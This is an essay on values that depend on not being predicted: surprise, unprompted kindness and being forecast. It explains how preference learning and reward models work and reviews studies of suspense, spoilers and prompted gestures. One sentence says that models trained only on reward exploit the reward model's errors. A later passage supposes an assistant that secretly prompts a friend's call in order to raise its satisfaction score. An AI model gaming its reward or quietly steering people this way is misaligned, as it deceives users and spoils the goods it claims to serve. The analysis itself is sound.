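# Human values that depend on not being predicted, and how preference learning handles them

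## What kinds of good depend on not being predicted?

Some things that people value lose part of their worth when someone predicts or asks for them. A reader who already knows the twist gets less from a novel. An apology that the injured person had to demand seems to count for less than one that came freely. Some people dislike learning that a company had predicted their choice. People do want many other goods, such as trains, salaries and medicines, to be predictable. The goods that prediction damages now matter in practice for artificial intelligence, because developers train many AI systems to predict what people will like and then supply it.

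These goods are easily grouped under a word like "spontaneity", but they differ in who or what does the predicting, what is predicted, and whether prediction itself is the problem.

### A party, a phone call and a shopper

A woman walks home from work on her birthday while her friends wait in her dark flat with a cake. If a colleague mentioned the plan at lunch, she still gets a party but loses the surprise. Her own prediction of the event spoils it, and she knows about that prediction because it is hers. Other people's predictions do no harm here, even though her friends know exactly what will happen and have probably guessed how she will react.

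Surprise can be defined as how far a person's belief moves when something happens. If she had thought a party was 5% likely, her belief jumps to 100% at the door. After the colleague's slip, it might start at 95% and rise by only five points. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions, some of which measure how unlikely the event was and others how much it changed the observer's beliefs.

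A change in belief is not quite enough to produce the emotion people associate with a surprise party. Nobody gasps on hearing the exact number of specks of dust on a desk, even though they didn't expect that number. Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact merits surprise only if it is both unexpected and significant to the person, which is why a stranger's surprise party leaves everyone else unmoved. They also note that surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, as in a surprise attack, and that the same fact cannot surprise someone twice, because the person now believes it.

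Two of Baras and Na'aman's variations on the party bear on what "foreseen" means. In one, the friends have left their bicycles in a row outside the building, but the guest of honour doesn't work out what is going on. She is surprised, though Baras and Na'aman think her surprise is unfitting because she should have expected the party. In the other, she has no evidence at all, but on the way home she daydreams about a party, talks herself into expecting one, and turns out to be right. She feels no surprise. So the expectation she actually holds spoils the moment, and the friends can only partly control that expectation by hiding the evidence. Foresight also takes away only part of the good, since a woman who has guessed the whole plan still has friends who threw her a party, and that still matters to her.

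An unprompted gesture is a kind act that the giver starts without anyone asking, reminding or obliging them, and a prompt can spoil it even if nobody predicted the act. For example, a man might get a phone call from an old friend he has not spoken to for a year, who is calling only to hear how he is. If the friend called because his wife told him to or an app reminded him, many people would say the man had received something less, even if the conversation were word for word the same.

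Whether an act was prompted is a separate question from whether it was expected. A friend who has called on every birthday for twenty years without being reminded makes a call that is unprompted but expected, while a call that the friend's wife ordered may come as a surprise. In real cases, spontaneity and surprise usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Niccum (2022) reports in *People underestimate the surprising impact of reaching out, study finds* that Lauren Min, a business scholar at the University of Kansas, found that people underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them. That result alone does not show whether people appreciate such a call because they did not expect it or because it was the caller's own idea.

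The man's pleasure in the call depends on what he believes caused it, so a reminder he never hears about doesn't reduce that pleasure. If he learns of it a year later, he might shrug and say that he enjoyed the call at the time. He might also feel that he had been wrong about what the call was. In that case the good lay in the cause itself, and the hidden reminder had removed it before he picked up the phone. People who think that only experience counts will reject this second reading. The disagreement is old, but it has some practical importance when software can send the reminder without his knowledge.

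In the third case, a shopper opens an online grocery and would rather the shop had not already worked out what they will buy next. Being predicted means that another person or a system forecasts one's choices or reactions. If the shopper has a good complaint, it is about what someone else believes about them. Their own forecast is irrelevant, since they may already know they are about to buy oat biscuits. Nor is anyone doing them a kindness that a prompt could spoil.

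It is harder to say what the shopper loses. A choice can probably still be free when someone has forecast it, so the loss does not seem to be one of freedom. People are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others can follow. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives the example of friends who can predict a person's choices because they know the person's preferences, although the choices remain genuine. Being known in this way is often pleasant, as when a friend orders the right drink before the other arrives.

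A better answer is that the loss can come from what the forecaster does with the prediction. If the shop fills the first page with the predicted basket, the shopper may never decide anything. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises a version of this worry, that personalisation appears to enhance a person's autonomy by serving their preferences but may reduce it by removing occasions for deliberate choice. This is an objection to acting on a forecast, though, and doesn't apply to a forecast that nobody uses.

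Whether it matters that the shopper knows about the forecast depends on the shopper. One shopper minds only if told about it, perhaps because hearing "we knew you'd pick that" makes the choice feel stale. Another minds if the shop uses the forecast, whether or not anyone tells them. A third minds that the forecast exists at all. This last attitude is the hardest to defend, but it is similar to the man's feeling about the hidden reminder, and it would be odd to respect one and dismiss the other without giving a reason.

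A person's own foresight spoils some goods, a prompt spoils others, and somebody else's prediction of the person spoils a third kind. A single event can involve more than one kind, and they can conflict. Friends who plan a good surprise party for a woman accurately predict when she will get home, which cake she likes, and whether she would hate a crowd. Their accuracy is part of why the party works. A blanket rule against predicting her, meant to protect "unpredicted goods", would prevent the party as well as the intrusion.

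Economists and philosophers call a preference belief-dependent when its satisfaction depends on what someone believes or expects, as well as on what happens. The woman's wish for a surprise depends on her own beliefs, and the shopper's wish depends on the shop's. The man's wish fits the term less neatly. He wants the call to have a certain history, and the only belief involved is his own about what that history was.

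### Unpredicted is not the same as random, novel, varied or private

Four neighbouring ideas tend to stand in for "unpredicted", partly because engineers find them easier to measure or to produce.

Randomness concerns how an event comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes between being haphazard, being unpredictable and happening by chance, and says that whether something happens by chance depends on the process behind it. A coin that lands heads after a toss got there by chance, but a coin that someone laid on the table heads up did not, though the two look identical. Being unpredicted is a relation between an event and a particular predictor. A surprise birthday party can be planned in detail and still be unforeseen by the person it is for. Conversely, a coin weighted to land heads 99 times in 100 still lands by chance, yet anyone can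 predict the result. Rolling dice on someone's behalf is therefore one way to stop them foreseeing an event, but often a poor one, because the result doesn't depend on what they would enjoy.

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish novelty, which depends on memory of what a person has met before, from surprise, which depends on what they expect. Their example is a driver who has just pressed the unlock button and finds the car door locked, which is surprising even though a locked car door is familiar. The model in *Novelty is not surprise* similarly defines novelty by how infrequent something has been and surprise by how unexpected it is given what the person believes about the world. It is less clear that something can be novel without being surprising. A traveller who booked a first trip to Venice a year ahead will meet something new that they fully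 expected, but the details will probably still surprise them. Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise may always accompany novelty for roughly that reason.

Variety is a property of a whole series, so a series can be varied and still predictable. A canteen that serves five different soups, one for each weekday in the same order every week, won't surprise anyone who has eaten there for a month.

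Privacy concerns who has access to facts about a person, so it differs from the shopper's complaint, though the two are similar and people often confuse them. A shopper who publishes every receipt has given up a good deal of privacy, but might still buy something tomorrow that no one predicted. Keeping a fact secret also does not stop anyone from predicting it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that political views, health conditions and financial status can all be inferred from innocuous-looking preferences, such as the style in which someone likes to receive answers. Access to a medical record can be restricted because the record already exists, whereas the shopper has not yet made the next choice, so there is no fact about it to protect.

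### How a system learns what people like

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their comparisons, ratings or choices. Developers turned to it because writing down what people want often fails. Lambert (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) traces the best-known method to problems that are hard to specify, and observes that people often cannot express their preferences. For example, most people can say which of two jokes made them laugh even if they cannot define a good joke.

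Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can already follow instructions. Developers have one or more such models produce two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record of that judgement consists of the question, the two answers and a label for the preferred one.

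From many such records the developers train a reward model, which is a model that gives each output a score, based on human judgements, for another system to maximise. In practice they often take a language model, remove its last layer and put in its place a part that returns a single number. The link between scores and judgements is usually a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

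P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. Under the formula, a score gap of 1 raises that probability to about 73% for the higher-scoring output, so roughly one person in four would prefer the lower-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores to make the comparisons people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 104. Liu and colleagues stress that only such differences can be learned from comparisons of this kind. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean five units of happiness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

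In the last step, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is imperfect and a language model trained only to maximise the score will learn to produce answers that exploit its errors. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

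Lambert lists preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. A surprise or a kind gesture would have to show up there, because no program can check whether a birthday party delighted someone the way it can check a sum.

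Predicted satisfaction is the score a system expects a person to give an outcome. Maximising it need not harm any of the goods described above. The friends in the dark flat were doing something like it, and they produced a surprise. Problems arise when the satisfaction depends on something the system changes while securing it. For example, an assistant might learn that its user is happiest on days when an old friend rings, and send the friend a reminder. The user is pleased by the call, so the score is high, but the call is no longer the friend's own idea. Or the assistant might learn that she loved the surprise party and arrange another every year, until she expects one each birthday. For the shopper, the damage may come even earlier, because the system has to predict them before it can please them. A system that maximises predicted satisfaction may therefore remove what made the outcome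 satisfying, while the score stays high.

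## Do people want to be surprised?

The loss of surprise matters only if people value being surprised, and much ordinary behaviour suggests they don't. People check the weather, read a restaurant's menu before booking, and ask a surgeon how long recovery will take. Entertainment is a good place to look for a preference for surprise, because knowing the name of a fictional murderer has no practical use. If readers would still rather learn it slowly, they must enjoy the wait itself.

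### A model of suspense and surprise

The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) modeled this taste in *Suspense and Surprise*, and many later studies have borrowed their model. In it, an audience cares about some question, such as who will win a match, and revises its belief sensibly as news arrives. Surprise is again how far the belief has just moved. Suspense is how far the audience expects its belief to move in the next moment, which they measure by the variance, or spread, of the beliefs it might hold then.

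Suspense and surprise can each occur without the other. Suspense depends partly on things that could have happened but didn't, while surprise depends only on what did happen. When a player takes a free kick in the last minute of a level match, there is a lot of suspense because a goal would almost settle the result. But if the ball goes over the bar, there is little surprise, because the audience's belief about the result hardly changes. A winning goal from 60 yards is very surprising, even though there is little suspense as the player strikes the ball.

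The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a detective story with one suspect. At the start, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance the butler did it. If the last chapter simply announces the answer, the reader's belief moves 50 percentage points, to either 0% or 100%, so the expected surprise is 0.5.

Now suppose the author adds a clue halfway through, which is equally likely to raise the reader's belief to 75% or lower it to 25%. The clue moves the belief by 0.25. If the reader is at 75% when the last chapter begins, there is a 75% chance that the butler turns out to be guilty, which moves the belief by another 0.25. There is a 25% chance that he turns out to be innocent, which moves it by 0.75. The expected surprise in the last chapter is therefore

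0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

The sum is the same for a reader at 25%. Adding the 0.25 from the clue gives 0.625, so a single clue increases the expected surprise by a quarter without changing the ending. But the author can't keep increasing it by planting false clues, because if readers are right to think the butler is 75% likely to be guilty after the clue, he has to be guilty in three out of four such stories.

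Suspense also rises when the author adds a clue. In the simplest version of the model, the suspense at each step is the square root of the variance of the next belief. The table gives the totals for both versions of the story and for a third version with a stronger clue.

| How the reader learns the answer | Total suspense | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Last chapter only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clue moves belief to 25% or 75%, then last chapter | 0.68 | 0.625 |
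| Clue moves belief to about 15% or 85%, then last chapter | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The third version has the most suspense that one clue can produce. Every story that starts at 50% and ends with a definite answer has the same total variance, 0.25. A chapter's suspense is the square root of its variance, so two fairly tense chapters add up to more suspense than one very tense chapter and one dull one. The stronger clue splits the variance evenly between the two chapters.

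Ely and colleagues prove that in a longer story, the most suspenseful plot keeps the reader leaning one way or the other, with twists that become rarer and bigger, and reveals the answer only at the end. The most surprising plot can reveal it earlier. With two clues instead of one, the expected surprise rises to 0.75, but in half of those stories the second clue settles the question and the last chapter adds no surprise. Those stories contain only 0.5 of surprise, the same as the story with no clues.

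If the model is right, a spoiler that gives everything away at once is the worst way to learn an ending. A change in belief should also be equally exciting whether the news is good or bad, although the audience may have separate feelings about the result. Ely and colleagues don't think this holds everywhere. They note that someone with nothing at stake will feel little suspense, and that someone waiting to hear how an operation went isn't in the mood to be entertained.

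People's reports of their feelings give some support to the suspense half of the model. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, designed a task based on blackjack to create different patterns of suspense. They found that people's feelings of suspense depended on what they expected to learn next, as the model implies.

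### What viewers and players do

To test the model on real audiences, researchers need to know what viewers believe from minute to minute. They can't keep asking a large audience, so they calculate what a well-informed viewer ought to believe. For football, they can use the betting odds to estimate how often each team is likely to score, then simulate the rest of the match thousands of times from each minute. A loyal fan who always expects to win may feel something different from what this calculation implies.

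In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) studied television audiences for English Premier League matches, using close to 50,000 minute-by-minute observations. They found that suspense, surprise and what they call shock all helped to explain how many people were watching. Shock is the gap between the current chances of each result and the chances before kick-off. If a strong favourite has been losing for an hour, shock stays high even though nothing new is happening.

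Studies of other sports disagree about whether suspense or surprise matters more. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues review several of them in *Beliefs That Entertain* (2024) and report that suspense had a much larger effect than surprise in the football study. In a study of 80 men's tennis matches, surprise had roughly two to five times the effect of suspense. Researchers who tracked the eyes of people watching Japanese baseball at home found that suspense held viewers' attention better than surprise, although viewers paid more attention to the advertisements after a surprising moment.

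The evidence that fans seek out evenly matched teams is weak. Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025), in *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*, note that earlier research has not consistently found that more people attend or watch matches when the result is uncertain. Their explanation is that suspense and surprise can move in opposite directions. In their simulations, a match between two equal teams that each average 0.5 goals has a suspense score of 6.89 and a surprise score of 1.17. When each team averages 2.5 goals, suspense falls to 6.03 and surprise rises to 1.74.

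Flepp and colleagues also measured more than 25,000 real matches in men's football and found less suspense than in balanced matches, particularly when top teams were playing. Top teams still draw many viewers, so people must also watch football for other reasons, and one may be company. University of Colorado Boulder's *Why we love watching Super Bowl live* (2026) describes research in which live viewing made people feel more connected to the crowd and to the person on screen. A fan who refuses to watch a recording may care more about sharing the match with other fans than about not knowing the result.

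Another weakness of audience totals is that they combine people who have been watching for an hour with people who have just arrived. Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022), in *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, separated the two groups. They followed 104 professional games of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, on the streaming site Twitch in 2019. Each game lasts up to 30 rounds, and the first team to win 16 rounds wins. Using records of more than 35,000 games, they could calculate a team's chance of winning from any score. For example, a team trailing by three rounds to six went on to win about 29% of the time.

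They then compared games that had reached the same round with different scores. After 20 rounds, for example, suspense is high at 10–10 and low at 6–14. When suspense was one standard deviation higher, viewers were 0.27 percentage points more likely to stay for the next round. Surprise had no detectable effect. Suspense also had no detectable effect on whether people joined a broadcast, a decision they made without seeing the score. This makes publicity or word of mouth a less likely explanation for the result.

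The effect is only 0.27 points, but about 95% of viewers stay from one round to the next anyway, and small differences add up over 30 rounds. Casual viewers, who had joined partway through, responded more than those who had been there from the start (0.59 points against 0.13). Simonov and colleagues calculate that suspense accounts for 9.2% of the range in audience growth among games that went to 30 rounds, so most of the difference between popular and unpopular broadcasts comes from other factors.

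When the same researchers used audience totals, surprise did appear to matter a little. They argue that totals mix the effects of the current round with those of earlier rounds, which is a problem for most of the sports studies. Flepp and colleagues say studies consistently find that both suspense and surprise drive demand during a game, and they cite the Twitch research as part of their evidence. But the estimates from people's decisions to stay or leave support only the claim about suspense.

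The largest study found that surprise discouraged people from playing again. Gandhi and colleagues analysed 2.8 million matches of League of Legends, an online game in which two teams of five spend about half an hour trying to destroy each other's base. They estimated each team's chance of winning at every minute and checked whether each player started another match within an hour. About 59% did. Winning raised that figure by 0.88 percentage points, a benchmark for the other effects.

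| One standard deviation more of | Change for losers | Change for winners |
|---|---|---|
| Suspense | up about 0.4 points | up about 0.2 points |
| Surprise | down about 0.2 points | down about 0.3 points |
| Average chance of winning during the match | down about 1.3 points | down about 0.9 points |

The last row has the biggest effects. Players were more likely to play again if they had spent the match expecting to lose, whether or not they lost. Gandhi and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please. A defeat hurts less if the player expected it, and a comeback feels better than a win that was never in doubt.

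Suspense and surprise are hard to separate in this study because matches high in one are usually high in the other. The study was also observational, so something else about surprising matches might have put players off. Still, the result is plausible. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that suspense lets both sides hope, while a surprise is good news for one team and bad news for the other, and the bad news is felt more strongly. A neutral spectator can enjoy a late comeback that upsets the five players on the losing team.

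They also used a computer to search for the version of the game that would maximise predicted continued play. Under their main model, the best version made the result clear sooner. The eventual winner's average chance of winning during the match rose from 70% to 83%, and average surprise fell from 0.06 to 0.04 a minute. Losers became 1.70 percentage points more likely to play again and winners 0.95 points less likely, for an overall gain of 0.38 points. A system that learned from these players how to maximise continued play would therefore have tended to make the game more predictable.

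The gain exists only in simulation. Gandhi and colleagues say the exercise would be invalid if players' tastes depend on what they are used to. For example, players might enjoy quick victories because they are rare, and would tire of them if a designer made them common.

Staying to watch or playing again is also an uncertain sign of enjoyment. Suspense can keep people watching a tense match to find out who wins, even when they would be happier going to bed. A player who has just lost may start another match out of annoyance. Gandhi and colleagues accept that the link between continued play and benefit to the player is uncertain, and suggest adding satisfaction surveys. They also point out that if a referee ignored a blatant breach of the rules, the shock might hold viewers' attention for a few minutes, but they would soon tire of a sport without rules.

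People can enjoy a match that is unpleasant to sit through, so asking them how they feel doesn't settle whether they want to be surprised. Live Science's *For Football Fans, Almost Losing Is Ideal* describes a study in which fans answered questions during the 24 commercial breaks of a televised game. Positive feelings contributed most to suspense, but negative feelings also contributed substantially, and one of the researchers argued that people sometimes enjoy a game because the bad feelings make the good ones stronger. A system that collected these fans' ratings at their lowest moment could easily infer that they wanted an easier win.

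### Unexplained kindness, unwanted knowledge and spoiled stories

There is less data outside entertainment, but some of it is closer to the surprise party. Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues (2005), in *The Pleasures of Uncertainty*, gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. The cards came from a "Smile Society" that promoted random acts of kindness. Some cards had the same text arranged under questions about who the givers were and why they did this, which made the gift seem explained without adding any real information. A few minutes later, people whose cards lacked the questions were in a better mood.

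In another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people watched a pleasant film based on a true story and then read two happy accounts of what became of the main character. Those who did not find out which account was true stayed cheerful longer. Other people, asked to predict how they would feel, did not foresee that uncertainty would help.

Everyone in the library was surprised when a stranger handed them a dollar, so these results don't show that people like surprises, though they are often taken as evidence of it. The groups differed in how easily they could explain the gift afterwards, and Wilson and colleagues argue that people get used to a good event once they have made sense of it. Explaining a pleasant surprise too well afterwards could therefore spoil part of it. But the effect concerned small pleasures over a few minutes, so it is weak evidence that people would rather not know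 who was behind a much larger gift, such as paying off their mortgage.

People also turn down information about their own future. In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) surveyed representative samples of adults in Germany and Spain about ten things they might learn. Between 85% and 90% did not want to know about bad events, such as when their partner would die, and between 40% and 70% did not want to know about pleasant ones, such as what they would get for Christmas. Only about 1% consistently wanted to know.

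The higher figures are weak evidence that people want to be surprised. A man who would rather not know when his wife will die wants to avoid years of dread. The answers about pleasant events are better evidence, and people were divided on those, so a rule of always telling them or never telling them would disappoint many. The questions were also hypothetical and the answers had no consequences, so some people who said they would refuse to know might look if they could actually find out.

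The reader who gets less from a novel because they know the twist is a more doubtful example than it seems. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave people short stories, including mysteries and stories with an ironic twist. People who first read a paragraph giving away the ending enjoyed the stories slightly more. If this result is right, the model of suspense and surprise is badly wrong about spoilers.

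Ely and colleagues were not persuaded, pointing out that the effect appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the story. Readers who receive a separate summary may guess what the experimenters hope to find and adjust their ratings to match.

Later experiments have tended to support the ordinary view that spoilers make stories less enjoyable. In *Spoiler Alert*, Johnson and Rosenbaum (2015) found that people thought unspoiled stories were more fun and more suspenseful. In *The Effect of Spoilers on the Enjoyment of Short Stories*, Levine, Betzner and Autry (2016) closely followed the original method and found that spoilers reduced enjoyment. So spoilers probably do some harm on average, but less than people's anger about them would suggest. Experiments that use short stories chosen by the experimenter may understate the harm, since a reader who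 has spent three years on a series of novels loses more when it is spoiled.

People also reread novels and rewatch favourite films. They wouldn't get much from this if surprise were the main attraction. Someone rereading a mystery already knows who the murderer is, but can enjoy seeing how the author concealed it.

### Bad news, learning and variety

Uncertainty is much less attractive when one of the possible outcomes is painful. De Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, asked volunteers to guess whether there was a snake under a rock on a computer screen. Whenever there was a snake, the volunteer received a painful electric shock. Volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50%, even more than when they knew a shock was coming.

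The model also predicts the most suspense at an even chance, so the same quantity can describe a thrilling penalty shoot-out and a miserable half-hour in a laboratory. A system that measured only how uncertain someone was, or how much their belief was about to change, could not distinguish the two.

In *An economic decision-making model of anticipated surprise with dynamic expectation*, Chan and Toyoizumi (2021) give bad surprises more weight than good ones. In their model, a surprise is the difference between what a person gets and what they expected on average, and its weight grows faster than its size. Suppose someone can have £50 for certain or an even chance of £100 or nothing. The gamble would leave them £50 above or below what they expected, and because the shortfall has more weight, they take the certain £50.

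If the gamble is a 1% chance of £5,000, the average is still £50, but the same person may now prefer to gamble. They will almost certainly end up £50 worse off than expected, but the small chance of a very large pleasant surprise outweighs that small disappointment. Chan and Toyoizumi designed the model to reproduce people's choices in earlier gambling experiments and did not run a new one. The model also fits everyday life fairly well. A surprise present is more like the 1% gamble than the even bet, because the worst likely result is an unwanted jumper.

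It is also unclear whether people enjoy surprise itself or something that comes with it, such as learning. Every frame of static on an untuned television is unpredictable, but nobody watches it for pleasure because there is nothing to find out, whereas a detective story gives the reader something to work out. The model can't easily separate the two explanations, because it defines both suspense and surprise by changes in a person's beliefs, which is more or less what learning is.

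In a game, the attraction might be the challenge. Psychologists use the word "flow" for the absorbed state people enter when a task is hard enough to stretch them but not to defeat them. Gandhi and colleagues found some evidence for this. Winners kept playing most when their team's chance of winning at the start had been about 57%. Among losers, there was no such peak within the range of chances that players faced.

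People who seem to want surprise may also just want variety, which a predictable rotation of canteen soups could satisfy. Similarly, someone who eats porridge every morning may do so because they like porridge, not because they want predictability. A record of past choices is therefore poor evidence of whether someone likes to be surprised. Recommendation researchers address part of this problem by counting an item as serendipitous only if the person did not expect it and liked it.

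A good test would give people the same enjoyable things with and without advance notice. The spoiler experiments come close to this, and their effects are modest and disputed. This suggests that surprise is a real but fairly small part of what people get from a story, and that researchers who attribute all of an audience's enjoyment to surprise are probably including enjoyment that comes from good characters and good company.

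Surprise seems to help most when a person cares what happens but would be content with any of the likely outcomes. Ely and colleagues mention a college applicant who receives a second letter saying that her acceptance was a mistake. Her belief changes about as much as it would if a rejection became an acceptance, but no one would choose the second letter for her. Even good news can be unwelcome to someone who needed time to prepare for it. A surprise weekend away may delight someone whose Saturday is free but cause trouble for someone who has to find a babysitter. People who arrange surprises may overlook this because they enjoy springing them.

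Often the person being surprised needs to know only part of the plan. If a man tells his wife to keep the weekend free and pack a coat, she can find a babysitter without knowing where they are going.

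## Is an unprompted gesture worth more than a requested one?

A woman wishes her husband would occasionally bring home flowers without her having to ask. If she tells him this and he then brings home tulips, she has flowers but may not have what she wanted. Watzlawick, Beavin and Jackson, in *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), called such a demand the "be spontaneous" paradox. Nobody can obey an order to be spontaneous, because doing something to obey an order isn't spontaneous. One of their examples is telling a man that he ought to enjoy playing with his children, as other fathers do. They thought such demands did the most damage when the person receiving them depended on the person making them and could not point out the contradiction, as a child often can't with a parent.

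The woman's request doesn't have to ruin every later bunch, because her husband may not have known she liked flowers until she asked. He buys tulips on Friday because she complained on Wednesday. But if he passes a flower stall in October and thinks of her, the idea of buying flowers is his own, even though he learned from her request what to buy. Either of them may find it hard to tell these two cases apart.

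The philosopher Jon Elster described a wider class of such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called them states that are essentially by-products, because they come about only as side effects of things people do for other reasons. Trying to fall asleep tends to keep a person awake, and people are usually less impressed when they notice someone trying to impress them. Elster allowed that a person can reach such a state indirectly, for example by taking a sleeping pill.

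Most kind acts can be done deliberately, so they are not by-products in this sense. Anyone can decide to buy a present, and the friends who spent weeks planning a birthday party were acting unprompted, though not on impulse. Elster's account fits two narrower cases. In one, the recipient tries to get an unprompted gesture by demanding it, which fails whatever anyone believes. In the other, a giver tries to prove how thoughtful they are. A man who rings an old friend in order to be thought a good friend will fail if the friend sees through him, though a skilled flatterer may succeed.

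The paradox explains why an act is no longer spontaneous once someone has requested it. Experiments on whether people much miss that spontaneity have produced conflicting results.

### Requested, offered and imposed help

Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome as Determinants*, found that people liked a helper more for agreeing to a request than for offering, which suggests that they don't value spontaneity above all. The study asked 149 students to imagine writing a history paper due on Monday while another student had the key book out from the library. In one version, the writer phoned and asked for the book. In another, the other student offered it. In a third, the writer said they didn't need it and the other student brought it anyway.

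The researchers also varied the outcome. In one version, the book saved the writer five hours. In the other, it was useless, and the lender left some notes in it, lost five hours of his own and thought he had done badly in an exam. The students rated how much they liked the lender from 1 to 10.

| Outcome | Requested | Offered | Imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book useful | 8.16 | 7.46 | 7.64 |
| Book useless, lender lost time | 7.04 | 5.40 | 6.35 |

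Overall, the students liked the lender more and felt more obliged to help him in return when they had asked for the book than when he had offered it. Greenberg and Saxe suggest that people judge their needs partly from their own behaviour, reasoning something like "If I asked for it, I must have needed it". Someone who believes they badly needed a book will be more grateful for it.

This study is poor evidence for the common belief that people resent help they have refused. Liking for the student who brought the book anyway did not differ significantly from liking for either of the others. An experiment by Brehm and Cole (1966), which Greenberg and Saxe describe, provides better evidence. People who received a favour when it was important for them to be free of obligation were less willing to reciprocate than people who had received no favour. They may have objected to the obligation more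 than to the help.

In an earlier experiment by Broll and colleagues, people stuck on a difficult logic problem got help from an expert consultant, and they liked the consultant less if they had asked for the help. Greenberg and Saxe think asking the consultant meant admitting to being less able, whereas the student with the library book just happened to have it. So a request can lower the worth of help when asking is humiliating. For example, a man who has to ask his son for money may wish the son had offered.

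Goranson and Berkowitz (1966) compared voluntary help with compulsory help. Someone secretly working for the researchers either chose to help the participant, helped because the experimenter's plan required it, or refused. The participant then worked for a supervisor. Participants worked harder after voluntary help than after compulsory help, and harder still when the supervisor was the person who had helped them.

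Surprise may explain some of the unprompted gesture's apparent advantage here, because the researchers had announced the compulsory help in advance, which made the voluntary help more surprising by comparison. Surprise can matter by itself. *Reactions To Receiving Expected And Unexpected Help From A Person Who Violates* (Morse, Gergen and colleagues, 1977) describes a contest about records for 60 white South African high school students, in which a quizmaster gave hints that enabled them to win a prize. Students who hadn't expected his help did more for him in return than those who had. Morse and colleagues suggest that unexpected help makes people feel more obliged to repay it. Greater liking for the quizmaster doesn't explain the difference, since reciprocity and liking were unrelated.

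The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when we consider who prompted the help. In the library story, the lender was responding to the person who needed the book, while in the experiment on compulsory help, the helper was responding to the experimenter. Schopler, a psychologist whose work Greenberg and Saxe review, argued that people react best to help when their own needs or wishes seem to have caused it. On that view, a man would react better to a friend's call if he had asked for it himself than if the friend's wife had prompted it, because her reminder suggests that the friend was thinking about her.

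### Kindness at a researcher's suggestion

*A Little Good Goes an Unexpectedly Long Way* (Kumar and Epley, 2022) reports the experiments that people most often cite to show the power of small kindnesses. In one, at a laboratory in Chicago, some members of the public received a small gift from another participant, while others chose an item for themselves as an unexpected part of their payment. Both groups valued their item at a little under $4, but people who had received a gift rated it as a much bigger event (8.39 out of 10, against 5.57) and were in a better mood.

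Everyone who had received something then divided $100 between themselves and a stranger, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision with real money. Those who had received a gift gave away $48.02 on average, and the others gave $41.20. The stranger had done nothing for them, so they can't have been repaying the giver. The groups were small, with 41 and 46 people, after Kumar and Epley excluded 13 of the original 100 pairs, mostly because someone had misunderstood the game. In a similar experiment with cupcakes in a park, the difference in mood was smaller, 3.51 against 2.86 on a scale from −5 to 5, and could plausibly be due to chance.

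An experimenter prompted the givers by encouraging them to give the item away, and 49 of the 50 people in the cupcake experiment did. UT Austin News' *Random Acts of Kindness Make a Bigger Splash Than Expected* reports a similar rate for an earlier experiment with hot chocolate, in which 75 of 84 people gave up their drink. The researchers truthfully told the recipients that a participant had chosen to give them the drink. The recipients might have been less touched if they had also known that about nine in ten people do this when a researcher suggests it.

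Kumar and Epley compared a present with a payment and showed that people prefer the present even when they could have picked the payment themselves. Testing whether prompting matters would have required a third group who received the same present and were told that the giver had been encouraged to give it. Still, the results fit the idea that the pleasure of a gesture depends on what the recipient believes caused it.

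The research on getting back in touch has the same limitation. Liu, Rim and colleagues, the group behind Lauren Min's remark that people underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them, tested this in *The surprise of reaching out* (2023). In one experiment, students wrote a note to a friend on campus they hadn't spoken to for a while, and the researchers delivered it. The writers predicted an appreciation score of 5.57 and the recipients reported 6.17, according to Simply Psychology's article of the same name. The students wrote because the researchers asked them to, so a prompted note can evidently still please people.

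Other experiments asked people to imagine the contact. Clearer Thinking's *Report #7* describes a repeat of one of these with 742 people. Those who imagined hearing from an acquaintance rated how much they would appreciate it at 4.77 out of 7, while those who imagined getting in touch predicted the acquaintance's appreciation at 4.46. The original study found a slightly larger gap. Clearer Thinking notes that the effect is small and that people might have picked acquaintances they would particularly like to hear from.

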